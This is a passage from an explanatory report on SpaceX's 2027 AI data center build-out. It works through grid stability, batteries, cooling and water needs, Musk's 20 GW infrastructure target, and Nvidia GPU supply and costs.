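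A gas turbine can't follow changes that fast. Its generator has to keep turning at a constant speed to hold the alternating current at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz. When demand jumps, the generator starts to slow down until the controls add fuel and the extra heat reaches the blades, which takes seconds. The frequency falls at a rate that depends on how large the jump is and how much energy the spinning parts hold:

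rate of fall = (jump in demand ÷ running capacity) × 60 ÷ (2 × H)

A generator's inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds its spinning parts could supply full output from their stored energy. For gas turbines it is usually a few seconds. If 1,200 MW of turbines are running without a grid connection, H is 3, and demand jumps by 120 MW, the frequency falls from 60 hertz at a rate of 1 hertz per second (0.1 × 60 ÷ 6). Protective equipment commonly disconnects a generator below about 58 hertz, so the turbines have around two seconds to respond.

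A battery has no heavy parts to speed up, so its electronics can switch it from charging to discharging in a fraction of a second. It can supply the extra 120 MW while the turbines catch up and absorb the surplus when demand drops. Supplying 120 MW for ten seconds takes only a third of a megawatt-hour, less than a tenth of what one Megapack holds.

Engineers can also use software to make the GPUs do useless calculations during the pauses, which keeps their power use steady. SemiAnalysis estimates that this would waste tens of millions of dollars of electricity a year at a gigawatt site. The grid connection makes the frequency much steadier because it spreads the swings in demand across the whole eastern US network, but a utility would still want SpaceX to limit the swings it passes on to the grid.

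Batteries also supply power when a turbine fails. If a 29 MW turbine stops and a spare needs ten minutes to start, the batteries must supply about 5 MWh, roughly the capacity of one Megapack. Fully charged, the 5.9 GWh of batteries could replace that turbine for more than eight days. SpaceX can therefore keep fewer spare turbines running, as long as the rest of the fleet produces enough to recharge the batteries afterwards.

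### Cutting demand when TVA asks

Such a large battery makes more sense as protection against losing grid power. TVA attached such a condition when it approved 150 MW for Colossus 1 in November 2024. Jeff Lyash, TVA's chief executive at the time, said TVA couldn't refuse xAI's request but could set conditions, according to LPM (2024), a public broadcaster in Kentucky. xAI promised to install Megapacks and to show that it could reduce its demand within 30 minutes of being asked. The site later had 150 MW of Megapacks, matching its grid supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*.

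Curtailment means using less grid power at the utility's request. It lets a utility accept a large customer without building extra power plants to serve it during the few hours a year when other demand peaks. The data center can keep its chips running if it can switch to its own power.

TVA's board has not disclosed the terms for Colossus 2. Novaknown, drawing on Canary Media, reports that the batteries could let the campus disconnect from the grid for four hours. Replacing a gigawatt from TVA for that long would take about 4 GWh. If the complex were also 300 MW short, it would need another 1.2 GWh, or 5.2 GWh in total. A fully charged 5.9 GWh battery would be just enough.

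The battery would also have to discharge at 1.3 GW. Cleanview lists the 119 Megapacks at Colossus 1 as delivering about 120 MW, or about 1 MW each. At that rate, 1,377 units could deliver about 1.4 GW. SpaceX would have almost no margin in either energy or power, and would have to finish installing the battery before relying on it.

Curtailment is most likely on very hot afternoons and very cold mornings. Hot afternoons are worse for SpaceX because its turbines produce less power and its cooling uses more. A battery that has been covering a shortage since the morning may already be half empty when TVA calls for curtailment.

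### Why batteries can't cover a lasting shortfall

ServerNews suggests that SpaceX will probably use batteries to make up the missing 300 MW, perhaps with more outside power. At 300 MW, 5.9 GWh of stored energy would last just under 20 hours. Recharging the batteries would then take about 6.5 GWh, because some energy is lost in storage. That would take nearly three days if the site had 100 MW to spare, and it would be impossible if the site were always short of power.

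A battery can cover an intermittent shortage indefinitely if there is enough surplus power to recharge it between shortages. For example, if demand exceeds supply by 300 MW for eight hours a day, the battery has to deliver 2.4 GWh, and SpaceX can recharge it in the other 16 hours with a surplus of about 170 MW.

Whether the battery can cover the shortfall therefore depends on average demand. The 2.74 GW figure assumes that every GPU runs at full power. If the chips average less than 89% of that, because some are waiting for work or under repair, 2.44 GW covers the average and the battery can handle the peaks, so a 300 MW shortfall is manageable. Storage losses lower that threshold slightly. The 0.7 GW shortfall possible in August 2027 would require average use of about 75%, which is low for chips this expensive.

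### What a shortage would look like

SpaceX would probably respond to a shortage by throttling the chips, or limiting how much power each can draw. Saving 300 MW out of 2.74 GW would require an 11% cut in power use. Computing output would fall by less than that, because chips use disproportionately more power at their highest speeds. Outsiders would have trouble detecting the throttling because nameplate compute would not change, but customers would notice slower training or less capacity than they had paid for.

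A sudden failure would be more visible. If a turbine trips, meaning its protective equipment disconnects it, the others have to carry its load. If they are already at their limit and the battery is empty, the frequency falls and more turbines trip, until SpaceX disconnects some halls or the whole site loses power. Training can resume later, but a customer using the chips to answer its own users' questions would be offline immediately.

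ThinkTennessee reports that even short outages cost one in five data center operators more than $1 million. A 2.4 GW complex would lose much more, $8 to $14 million in rent for each hour offline, if each gigawatt earned the $30 to $50 billion a year that SemiAnalysis expects.

SpaceX could also leave new halls switched off until it has power for them. Something similar happened in January 2026, when Colossus 2 lacked the cooling to run all its announced GPUs at full power. Epoch AI then expected the site to reach 1 GW by May, according to 3DTested, but it was still slightly short in mid-June. In 2027, a widening gap between SpaceX's nameplate figures and outside estimates would suggest that installed chips lacked power or cooling. A request to keep the temporary turbines past July would be another warning sign.

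### Copying the mix elsewhere

Colossus 2 gets about 1 GW from the grid for 2.4 GW of compute. To add 10 GW of compute with the same mix, SpaceX would need about 4.2 GW of new grid supply in 2027. That is as much as all the generating capacity TVA has under construction, and SpaceX would also have to find supply in other regions.

A site with enough turbines can run without the grid. Colossus 2 nearly did for most of its first year because MLGW supplied so little power. In July 2026 it had 1.7 GW of temporary turbines for a little over 0.9 GW of IT power. Other companies are also building large off-grid plants. Google, for example, is installing 930 MW of turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

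A copy of Colossus 2 without grid power would need about 3.5 GW of turbines, nearly three times the capacity of Southaven's permanent plant. This assumes 2.4 GW of compute, a PUE of 1.2 and the same allowance for spares as at Southaven. The site would also need enough gas and the permits for that capacity.

Batteries would be easier to copy. At the same ratio to compute as Colossus 2, 10 GW of data centers would need about 25 GWh of batteries, roughly half of what Tesla installed worldwide in 2025. An off-grid site could use less storage, because no utility would ask it to curtail. Its battery would only have to absorb power swings and cover the minutes before a spare turbine starts. However, it would have to do this every time, because the site would have no grid power to fall back on if the battery failed.

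SpaceX could start new sites on turbines and connect them to the grid later, as it did at Colossus 2. If the connection took 21 months again, a site bought in December 2026 would get grid power in September 2028, so it would have to run on its own turbines throughout 2027. At the Arizona site, the $3.6 billion of grid upgrades could take even longer.

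## Cooling, and why SpaceX plans 20 GW of it

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a site that draws a gigawatt must remove about a gigawatt of heat. SpaceX seems to have reached the limit of its cooling at Colossus 2 in January 2026. In October the company told investors that power, cooling and other infrastructure were holding back AI more than chips were, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call.

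### From the chip to the outside air

A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs. At 2 kilowatts each, they give off about 144 kilowatts of heat, as much as a hundred electric space heaters, from a cabinet not much bigger than a refrigerator. Fans would have to push 12 cubic meters of air through the rack every second to remove that heat if the air warmed by 10°C. Water warming by the same amount would need to flow at 3.4 liters a second.

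The heat first passes into a cold plate, a copper block that sits on top of the chip and has narrow channels inside. Coolant, usually water with some antifreeze, runs through the channels and out of the rack to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. In the heat exchanger, thin metal plates let heat cross from the rack's loop to a larger facility loop without the two liquids mixing. The loops are separate because dirt that is harmless in a wide outdoor pipe could block a cold plate.

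The facility loop takes the heat outdoors, where the operator has a choice of equipment. The figures here are rough engineering values for 1 GW of heat.

| Equipment | How it works | Coldest water it can supply | Electricity | Water use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cooler | Fans blow outside air over pipes, as in a car radiator | A few degrees warmer than the air | 20 to 40 MW | Almost none |
| Air-cooled chiller | A compressor and refrigerant pump heat into warmer air, as in an air conditioner | Colder than the air | About 250 MW on a hot day | Almost none |
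| Evaporative tower | Some of the water evaporates and cools the rest | Usually colder than the air, depending on humidity | 10 to 30 MW | Up to 36,000 cubic meters a day, plus drainage |

Pumps have to keep running whenever the chips do. If heat stops leaving a rack that produces 144 kilowatts and circulates 150 liters of coolant, the coolant warms by 10°C in about 44 seconds. The chips then slow down or switch off to avoid damage. Operators therefore put the pumps on battery power and install spares. At SpaceX's early sites near Memphis, which reportedly had no backup cooling at first, a fault could have stopped racks within a minute or two.

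### Warm water and hot summers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin systems can take cooling water at 45°C, and that data centers using water this warm would need no chillers. The water still absorbs heat because the chips run much hotter. If the water warms by 10°C, it leaves the rack at 55°C, well above the outside air temperature almost anywhere, so a dry cooler can remove the heat with fans alone.

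Summer afternoons usually reach about 33°C in Memphis and 35°C in south Texas. A dry cooler might deliver water 6°C warmer than the air, and the heat exchanger adds perhaps another 3°C. On a 35°C afternoon, the coolant would reach the racks at 44°C, just under Nvidia's limit. But Memphis has had days of 42°C, which would raise the coolant to 51°C. Large groups of dry coolers also tend to draw in some of their own hot exhaust. If that warmed the incoming air by 4°C, the coolant would reach 48°C on an ordinary 35°C afternoon.

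Chillers would then remove only the last few degrees. If coolant leaves the racks at 55°C and must return at 45°C, and dry coolers bring it down to 48°C, chillers remove the remaining 3 of the 10 degrees, or 30% of the heat. SpaceX could also spray water on the dry coolers or slow down the chips for a few hours. Huang's claim is therefore roughly right for most of the year at these sites, but a company that rents out computing around the clock would take a risk by installing no chillers.

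Data centers still need some colder water, because fans cool part of each GB300 rack and the hall has to be cool enough for people to work in. Vera Rubin racks put nearly all their heat into liquid, which shrinks the share cooled by air, although storage and network equipment will often still rely on cool air.

SpaceX may not use Nvidia's standard rack. In August Musk said the company would put an "optimized" Vera Rubin computer in its planned Starmind satellites and use the same design on the ground, according to SpaceX's transcript. He called it a radical simplification that would cost less. A computer designed for orbit must shed its heat through radiators, which work better when hot, so the design may tolerate warm coolant well. But SpaceX has to order much of its cooling equipment before it has run many of these computers, so chillers are the safer purchase because they can supply almost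 any temperature the final design needs.

### How much water 1 GW needs

The flow through the loop depends on the heat, the temperature rise and water's heat capacity, which is about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per degree:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise) = 1,000,000 kW ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 24,000 kg per second

That is 24 tonnes of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The loop recirculates the water, so it doesn't consume it. Pumping it takes about 10 MW if the pumps have to raise the pressure by 3 bar, and the rack loops need a similar amount of power. Letting the water warm by 20°C would halve the flow, but the water would come out 10°C hotter and the last chips it passed would run closer to their temperature limit.

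Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing 1 GW takes 417 kilograms a second, or 36,000 cubic meters (9.5 million gallons) a day. Evaporation leaves behind minerals that would coat the pipes, so a cooling tower also has to drain some water. If the operator lets minerals build up to four times their original concentration, drainage adds a third to the water use, for a total of 48,000 cubic meters a day.

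Full evaporative cooling for the 10 GW that SpaceX wants to add would take 480,000 cubic meters of water a day, roughly what Memphis's public water system pumps for the whole city. No single site would need that much, but even a tenth of it would be a large demand on a small town or a county in the Arizona desert.

### Water at Memphis and Starbase

The original plan for Colossus 1 was to cool it with city water. In 2024 Memphis's utility expected the site to need about a million gallons (3,800 cubic meters) a day. By the arithmetic above, that would remove 80 to 105 MW of heat, depending on how much water the towers drained. The first cluster was 130 MW, so this would be most of its heat. Residents objected because the water comes from the Memphis Sand aquifer, which also supplies the city's drinking water.

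xAI responded with a plan for an $80 million recycling plant. It would take treated wastewater that the city now releases into the Mississippi River, filter it through ceramic membranes and supply 13 million gallons a day for industrial use. That is about 49,000 cubic meters, almost exactly what 1 GW of evaporative cooling needs with drainage included. The plant would therefore be large enough for Colossus 1 three times over, but it could serve less than half of the 2.4 GW planned for Colossus 2. It also saves drinking water only after it starts running.

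At Colossus 2, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues identified the 119 machines outside the first building in August 2025 as air-cooled chillers, which run on a closed loop and evaporate almost no water. Evaporative cooling for all 946 MW that Epoch AI estimated for the complex in June 2026 would have consumed about 9 million gallons a day, not counting water drained from the system.

Saving water takes more electricity. Chillers for 1 GW of heat may draw 250 MW on a hot afternoon, which would require about 300 MW of gas turbines, including spares. At that rate, a PUE of 1.2 is too low for the hottest hours, even if it is right as an average over the year. For the 2027 target, chillers for 10 GW of new compute would need about 2.5 GW at peak, while dry coolers would need 0.2 to 0.4 GW. If SpaceX can run its new halls mostly on warm water, it could cut peak demand by about 2 GW, more than the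 permanent Southaven plant can produce.

Gas turbines can use water too. Most of the temporary turbines at Southaven appear to use water injection to limit nitrogen oxides, which takes up to about as much water as fuel by weight. A gigawatt of simple-cycle turbines burns roughly 4,500 tonnes of gas a day, so it could use up to about 4,500 cubic meters of purified water a day, an eighth of what evaporative cooling would take. A data center with closed-loop cooling can therefore still need a substantial water supply for its power plant.

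SpaceX has said little in public about how it will cool the data centers at Starbase. The region depends on the Rio Grande, whose reservoirs have been low for years, so large evaporative towers running on river water seem unlikely. Dry coolers or air-cooled chillers would avoid that problem, but Starbase is on the coast, where salt in the air corrodes their thin metal fins. Manufacturers sell protective coatings, which add cost and some delay. Seawater could carry away a great deal of heat, but SpaceX would need permits to draw it in and discharge it warm, and those would be hard to get in time for 2027.

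### Six thousand chillers

Each chiller at the first phase of Colossus 2 can handle about 1.7 MW (200 MW ÷ 119 chillers), so cooling a gigawatt takes about 600. Cooling 10 GW of new compute the same way would take about 6,000 chillers, or 16 a day throughout 2027.

Manufacturers such as Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls and Daikin build large chillers in several countries, but they also supply hospitals, factories and other data center companies. Buyers have recently waited from several months to more than a year. Compressors, which need precise machining, and the electronic drives that control them are usually what limit production. Still, a chiller is much easier to make than a turbine, because it requires nothing as difficult as casting single-crystal blades. A manufacturer can add an assembly line in a year or two.

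Cooling with warm water would reduce the chiller shortage as well as the electricity bill. If chillers had to handle only 30% of the heat, SpaceX would need about 1,800 of them for 10 GW instead of 6,000. It would also need perhaps 10,000 dry coolers of 1 MW each, but these are mainly pipes, fins and fans, and many more factories can make them.

Coolant distribution units could be harder to get, because they have to match the racks' flow, pressure and connectors. A gigawatt needs about 670 units of 1.5 MW each, plus spares. Production has grown quickly since liquid cooling became standard for AI chips. Large pumps are a smaller problem, because 80 ordinary industrial pumps, each moving 300 liters a second, could circulate the facility water for a gigawatt.

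SpaceX could make some of this cooling equipment itself. It already cools its rocket engines by running propellant through narrow channels in their walls, much as a cold plate cools a chip, but under far harsher conditions. In August Musk compared the company's move into data centers to the New York Yankees playing a little league team. The engineering may well be easy for SpaceX, but building, delivering, connecting and leak-testing thousands of units on time will be harder. A leak in a rack can destroy equipment worth millions of dollars.

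The first large test of SpaceX's cooling will come in summer. Musk said in October that SpaceX would finish a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin processors by the end of June 2027, according to 金融界. Vera Rubin will probably draw considerably more power than a GB300, but even if each processor drew only as much, the cluster would give off 0.88 GW of heat. Cooling it the way SpaceX cooled the first phase of Colossus 2 would take more than 500 chillers. The cluster would start work just before the hottest weeks of the year, when a shortage of cooling would be most apparent.

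### What Musk meant by 20 GW

The 20 GW plan first came up on the August call, when Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas asked how confident Musk was about getting the permits, chips and turbines for about 10 GW of compute. Musk didn't address permits, but said SpaceX was aiming far higher for power, cooling and electrical equipment, with a "tentative target" of 20 GW online by the end of 2027. SpaceX would start projects that added up to 20 GW, he said, but about a quarter would probably run late, leaving the company with close to 15 GW "at the power plant level".

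Musk said SpaceX wanted "far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs" because GPUs cost so much more than the equipment around them. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* therefore treated 15 GW as his real forecast. Patra and Kapadia (2026) did the same in *SpaceX postQ*, calling it the more realistic outcome.

In August, Musk gave 20 GW as the total that would be online by the end of 2027. In October, he described it as an addition. The Chinese account says he plans to add 20 GW of power, cooling and related infrastructure during 2027, and Cape Fear Advisors independently describes the plan as 20 GW of "incremental" power and cooling, which Musk called difficult but not impossible. SpaceX expects to end 2026 with up to 3 GW of compute, which needs about 3.6 GW of facility power, so adding 20 GW would bring the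 total to about 23.6 GW rather than 20 GW.

Even if every project finished on time, 23.6 GW of facility power could support 19.7 GW of compute at a PUE of 1.2, slightly less than the 20 GW that Musk called a small possibility. SpaceX would need more efficient sites to reach 20 GW, unless it was measuring the 20 GW of infrastructure by the chips it could support.

### Idle chips against idle cooling

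A contract with Google offers a simple test of Musk's reasoning. Google is paying $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, according to Bavto (2026), a writer at the data center directory Baxtel. At 2 kilowatts each, those GPUs give off 0.22 GW of heat, which takes about 130 chillers of the size at Colossus 2 to remove. If a chiller costs $1 million installed, which is probably a high estimate, all 130 cost about as much as four days of Google's rent. Leaving the GPUs idle for a week to wait for chillers would therefore lose more in rent than the chillers cost.

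But a spare chiller is no use without a building, transformers and a power supply, so a fairer comparison includes everything around the chips. SpaceX hasn't published how its spending divides between the chips and the rest. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Nscale, a British AI cloud company, pays $28.1 million per megawatt for equipment and about $37 million for everything at its Monarch project. The difference, $8.9 million per megawatt, is a rough estimate of the cost of everything around the chips. The table scales this to 1 GW and includes interest at the 5.9% that SpaceX pays on its first bonds. The lifetimes are assumptions.

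| For 1 GW of compute | Computing equipment | Building, power and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $28.1 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Assumed useful life | 5 years | 15 years |
| Value lost in a year | $5.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Interest for a year | $1.6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of a year spent idle | $7.3 billion | $1.1 billion |

An idle gigawatt of chips costs more than six times as much as an idle gigawatt of the rest of the data center. Building an extra gigawatt of the rest is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 15% chance that chips would sit idle without it ($1.1 billion ÷ $7.3 billion). If the Nscale figure leaves out the on-site power plant, adding $5 billion for one raises the threshold to about 24%.

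Counting lost rent makes the case much stronger. Musk guessed in August that Rubin chips would earn $30 to $50 per watt. If that is a yearly figure, a gigawatt earns at least $30 billion a year, and the threshold falls to 4%, or 6% with the extra power plant. Musk's argument holds up well on these numbers, especially for the first few spare gigawatts. The last of the 20 gigawatts is harder to justify, because SpaceX would need it only if about 40% of the plan ran late.

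The surplus is still expensive to build. If everything in the October plan arrived on time, 8 GW would be left over after supplying the 10 GW of new compute. That 8 GW could support another 6.7 GW of chips and would cost about $59 billion at Nscale's prices, which SpaceX would have to spend before it earned any rent from the space. SpaceX could fill the empty halls in 2028 if that year's chips can use the same cooling and power equipment.

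SpaceX claims that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year, but Bavto points out that the company did not say on the August call whether the calculation covers the power and cooling plant or only the GPUs. At $30 billion of revenue a year, equipment costing $28.1 billion would pay for itself in about 11 months, before running costs. Including the surrounding infrastructure, it would take almost 15 months, and longer still with a large surplus.

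Money may also be the wrong way to judge spare projects, because they use turbines, transformers and electricians that the other projects need. If each building holds 500 MW of compute, 20 GW of facility power would serve about 33 buildings instead of the 20 that the compute target requires. If each takes five months to build, SpaceX would have about 14 under construction at any time rather than eight or nine. If skilled workers are the limit, starting 33 buildings could delay all of them. The plan makes most sense if SpaceX prepares many sites and then moves crews and equipment to the ones where permits and power arrive first.

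The value of the spare halls also depends on whether memory chips or power and cooling are scarcer. In August Musk named memory chips as the limiting factor for AI, but in October he pointed to power and cooling. If chips turn out to be scarcer, the spare halls will stay empty for longer, although the table suggests that would harm SpaceX less than having too few halls.

### How much delay the plan can absorb

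Musk gave the allowance for delay in August, when the 20 GW was still a total and the compute target was about 10 GW. The table assumes a PUE of 1.2 and that a quarter of the plan runs late. On those assumptions, 10 GW of compute needs 12 GW of facility power, which left 3 GW to spare from an expected 15 GW. With the same infrastructure plan, raising the compute target to 13 GW would have increased the need to 15.6 GW, more than the expected supply. The last two rows show the October plan with a further problem added.

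| Case | Available (GW) | Needed (GW) | Margin (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW in total, of which 15 GW arrives | 15.0 | 15.6 | −0.6 |
| 20 GW in total, delays affect only what SpaceX adds in 2027 | 15.9 | 15.6 | +0.3 |
| 20 GW added, of which 15 GW arrives | 15.0 | 12.0 | +3.0 |
| The same, but the 15 GW is the full rating of gas turbines | 12.4 | 12.0 | +0.4 |
| The same, but power and cooling run late at different sites | 11.3 | 12.0 | −0.7 |

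If 20 GW is the total and only 15 GW is ready on time, SpaceX could run 12.5 GW of compute, just short of the target. The second row is slightly better because the roughly 3.6 GW due by the end of 2026 should already be running by then. The October meaning is much safer because SpaceX could add its 10 GW of compute even if 40% of the new infrastructure missed the deadline.

Part of that safety margin may disappear in practice. If "at the power plant level" refers to the combined rating of gas turbines, only about 83% of that rating is firm capacity, though this reduction wouldn't apply to any grid power. Cooling also needs spares, but a few extra chillers cost little.

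The last row matters more, because a hall needs power and cooling in the same place. If a quarter of sites are late with power, a quarter are late with cooling, and the delays are unrelated, only 56% of sites have both (0.75 × 0.75). That is 11.3 of the 20 GW, enough for 9.4 GW of compute. If the same sites are late with both, 15 GW is ready. SpaceX can raise the share of sites with both by moving chillers between sites, which is much easier than moving a grid connection or a gas pipeline.

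All these margins are for 31 December 2027, but power and cooling have to stay ahead of chip deliveries all year. Chips delivered in the spring would sit idle if the capacity to run them arrived in the autumn. In early November 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 GW under construction at SpaceX's sites and had identified more than 9 GW in all. Even if all of that was new capacity, outsiders had yet to identify sites for more than half of the 20 GW.

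## Getting the chips and paying for them

GPUs are the most expensive part of a data center. SpaceX needs several million of them for its 2027 expansion and plans to buy only from Nvidia. By early December 2026, it had announced dedicated financing for less than a fifth of them.

### How many GPUs 10 GW takes

Nvidia sells its largest AI systems as racks of 72 GPUs. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) puts the power draw of a GB300 rack at 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kilowatts per GPU, close to the 2 kilowatts that SpaceX's prospectus implies. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which SpaceX expects to install for most of 2027, also holds 72 GPUs but draws more power. Industry estimates in early 2026 ranged from about 190 kilowatts in a power-saving setting to about 230 at full power.

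| System | Power per rack (kW) | Power per GPU (kW) | GPUs for 10 GW | Racks for 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 144 | 2.0 | 5.0 million | 69,000 |
| Vera Rubin, power-saving | 190 | 2.6 | 3.8 million | 53,000 |
| Vera Rubin, full power | 230 | 3.2 | 3.1 million | 43,000 |

SpaceX's target is in watts, so the company needs fewer chips to reach it if each chip draws more power. At Musk's rate of about 200,000 processors a month, SpaceX would add 6.3 to 7.7 GW of Vera Rubins in a year, instead of 4.8 GW of GB300s. That is still 2.3 to 3.7 GW short of 10 GW. To add 10 GW in a year, SpaceX would have to install an average of 260,000 to 320,000 Vera Rubin GPUs a month. These figures could change if SpaceX's own version of the rack draws a different amount of power.

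The 10 GW that SpaceX now wants to add would take an estimated three to four million Rubin GPUs. The Decoder estimated in August that the expansion could take over two million, when the target was about 10 GW in total, or 8.6 GW more than the 1.4 GW already installed. By the table's figures, adding 8.6 GW takes 2.7 to 3.3 million GPUs. The Decoder gave no power per GPU, but two million would mean 4.3 kilowatts each. It may have assumed that the target included cooling and power losses, which SpaceX's measure does not, since it leaves out cooling. Adding 20% for cooling and losses raises the power per GPU from 3.2 to 3.8 kilowatts, and 8.6 GW is then enough for about 2.2 million GPUs.

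### From wafer to rack

Almost all advanced AI chips start at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms. It builds circuits on round silicon wafers, then cuts the wafers into chips. Each Rubin GPU combines two chips made on TSMC's N3 process, each as large as TSMC's machines can print. In the next step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts both chips on a thin base with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around them. The base carries thousands of fine wires, so the GPU can read its memory much faster than across an ordinary circuit board.

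Three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They stack a dozen memory chips and connect them with vertical wires, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory of the same capacity. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the GPUs into racks with processors, network switches, power supplies and cold plates, and test the racks before shipping.

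The table compares what 10 GW of Vera Rubin would need with rough estimates of what the industry could make in 2026. It assumes 20 working GPUs from each N3 wafer and 14 from each packaging wafer.

| Step | Needed for 10 GW | Industry output or capacity around 2026 | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers for GPUs | 160,000 to 190,000 | About 1.5 million a year | 11 to 13% |
| Packaging wafers | 220,000 to 270,000 | About 1.4 million a year | 16 to 19% |
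| HBM | 7.2 to 8.7 billion gigabits | About 30 billion gigabits | 24 to 29% |
| Racks of 72 Nvidia GPUs | 43,000 to 53,000 | 60,000 to 70,000 | 60 to 90% |

The share is smaller for wafers, packaging and memory because Google, Amazon, AMD and others buy them too. Phone and computer makers also use N3. All these figures should be higher in 2027, but how much higher depends mostly on factories the suppliers began building in 2024 and 2025.

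Musk called memory the limiting factor in August, saying that output was growing about 20% a year and demand 200%. If HBM output grew by 20% from 30 billion gigabits, the increase would be 6 billion, less than SpaceX alone would need. If SpaceX got all it needed, other buyers would get less than in 2026. However, HBM output can grow faster than memory output as a whole, because manufacturers can convert lines that make ordinary memory. They have a strong reason to do so while AI companies pay more, but converting a line takes months and the new stacks have to pass Nvidia's tests.

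Nishball and colleagues agreed with Musk in June. They concluded that chips had replaced power as the industry's main limit, because supplies of N3 wafers and HBM were too small to keep up with the data centers under construction, and they expected this to last for the next few years. By autumn, Musk was more worried about power and cooling, which seems to contradict their conclusion. But chips can be the main limit for the industry while power and cooling are the main limits for SpaceX, if Nvidia gives SpaceX an unusually large share of its chips.

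For a GPU to count toward the total on 31 December 2027, TSMC has to start its wafer by about the end of June. The wafer spends three to four months at TSMC, and packaging, rack assembly, shipping and installation add roughly another three or four. Nvidia said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin was in full production and that customers would get systems in the second half of 2026. SpaceX expects its first large deliveries in the first half of 2027.

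### A "very significant percent" of Nvidia's GPUs

Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX's "understanding with NVIDIA" was that it would receive "a very significant percent of their GPUs next year", according to SpaceX's transcript. An understanding is weaker than a purchase contract, and Musk gave no number. SpaceX needs such a large share of NVIDIA's GPUs that it can't meet its target unless his statement is true.

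Nvidia's forecasts suggest, as a rough estimate, that 10 GW would take more than half of the company's 2027 sales. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected $500 billion of orders for Blackwell (the generation that includes the GB300) and Rubin through 2026. In March 2026 he expected at least $1 trillion through 2027, which leaves about $500 billion for 2027 alone. Huang has also said that Nvidia earns about $35 billion from each gigawatt of data center, while the Nscale project's computing equipment costs $28.1 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, 10 GW would bring Nvidia $280 to $350 billion, or 56 to 70% of the $500 billion. Nvidia has probably raised its plans since March, but even if it sold twice as much in 2027, SpaceX would still need about a third of those sales.

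SpaceX already seems to get a large share of Nvidia's output. The 60,000 to 70,000 racks forecast for 2026 hold 4.3 to 5 million GPUs, an average of 360,000 to 420,000 a month. If SpaceX was installing 200,000 GB300s a month in the autumn, it was taking about half of that average. Its share of shipments at the time was probably smaller, because Nvidia was surely shipping more than its yearly average by then and some of the GPUs may have been in storage before they were installed. Even so, the comparison makes Musk's claim more believable than the same claim from a new customer.

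Other buyers will want those GPUs. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has announced at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 10 GW of data center capacity in the first seven months of 2026. Both build-outs will take several years, and most of Microsoft's new capacity arrives in late 2027 and 2028, so SpaceX may face less competition in early 2027 than the totals suggest.

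Companies that avoid Nvidia still compete for the same parts. Anthropic has announced up to 5 GW of Amazon systems and about 3.5 GW of Google's TPUs, and OpenAI has announced 6 GW from AMD and about 2 GW from Amazon. All of these chips need HBM and advanced packaging, and some also need N3 wafers.

Huang said in 2024 that Nvidia tries to allocate chips fairly and sees no point in sending them to customers whose data centers aren't ready. This favors SpaceX if it can build halls before its chips arrive. Leaving chips idle would also cost far more than leaving cooling equipment idle. But Nvidia has reasons to limit how much it sells to any one buyer. If it sold half its output to SpaceX, it would depend heavily on SpaceX's finances and would push its other customers toward AMD, Google and chips of their own.

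### Why SpaceX buys only from Nvidia

On the August call, Musk said SpaceX had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia because Vera Rubin was the best architecture. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say SpaceX's AI business had seriously considered Google's TPUs and AMD's chips, and that Nvidia probably won mainly by offering help with financing. Both explanations could be true. Promising to buy only from Nvidia may also have secured SpaceX a larger allocation in a year when Nvidia can't supply everyone.

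Using one supplier makes construction faster because engineers can design a hall's cooling, power supply and floor plan once and repeat them at every site. But Bavto points out that it also makes the whole program's schedule depend on a single supply chain. If Nvidia finds a fault in the new racks or a memory maker falls behind, SpaceX's halls are not ready to take another design.

A smaller problem of this kind may have arisen in December. Nvidia was re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan for compliance with US rules, according to a Taipei Times report cited in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). There is no evidence that these shipments included SpaceX's orders. But Taiwan makes much of the world's AI hardware, and a long hold there would be hard to work around.

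Musk's longer-term answer to the chip shortage is Terafab, a factory he plans in Texas. It should start producing in volume in 2028, too late for the 2027 target, which needs wafers started by about June 2027. A new chip factory usually takes two to three years to build and equip, and engineers then spend months adjusting hundreds of process steps before enough of the chips work. Terafab would also need packaging and HBM, which are already scarce.

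Terafab may not make the kind of chip SpaceX now buys. Nishball and colleagues think small specialized chips, similar to those in Tesla's cars, are more likely to be used in orbit than Nvidia's large GPUs. For Musk's optimistic case, they assume Terafab adds about a million wafers a month by 2040, several times TSMC's current N3 capacity. Only a factory planned on that scale would add much to the world's chip supply, and it would do so in the 2030s.

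### What 10 GW costs

Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt differ by more than a factor of two.

| Estimate | Cost per GW | Cost of 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Fear Advisors, for SpaceX | $22.5 to $34.5 billion | $225 to $345 billion |
| Nscale's Monarch project, from the same newsletter | About $37 billion | $370 billion |
| Nishball and colleagues, 16 B300 GPUs for $1.4 million | $46 billion | $460 billion |
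| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | $50 billion | $500 billion |

The third row divides $1.4 million by the 30.5 kilowatts the 16 GPUs draw. It includes the data center around them.

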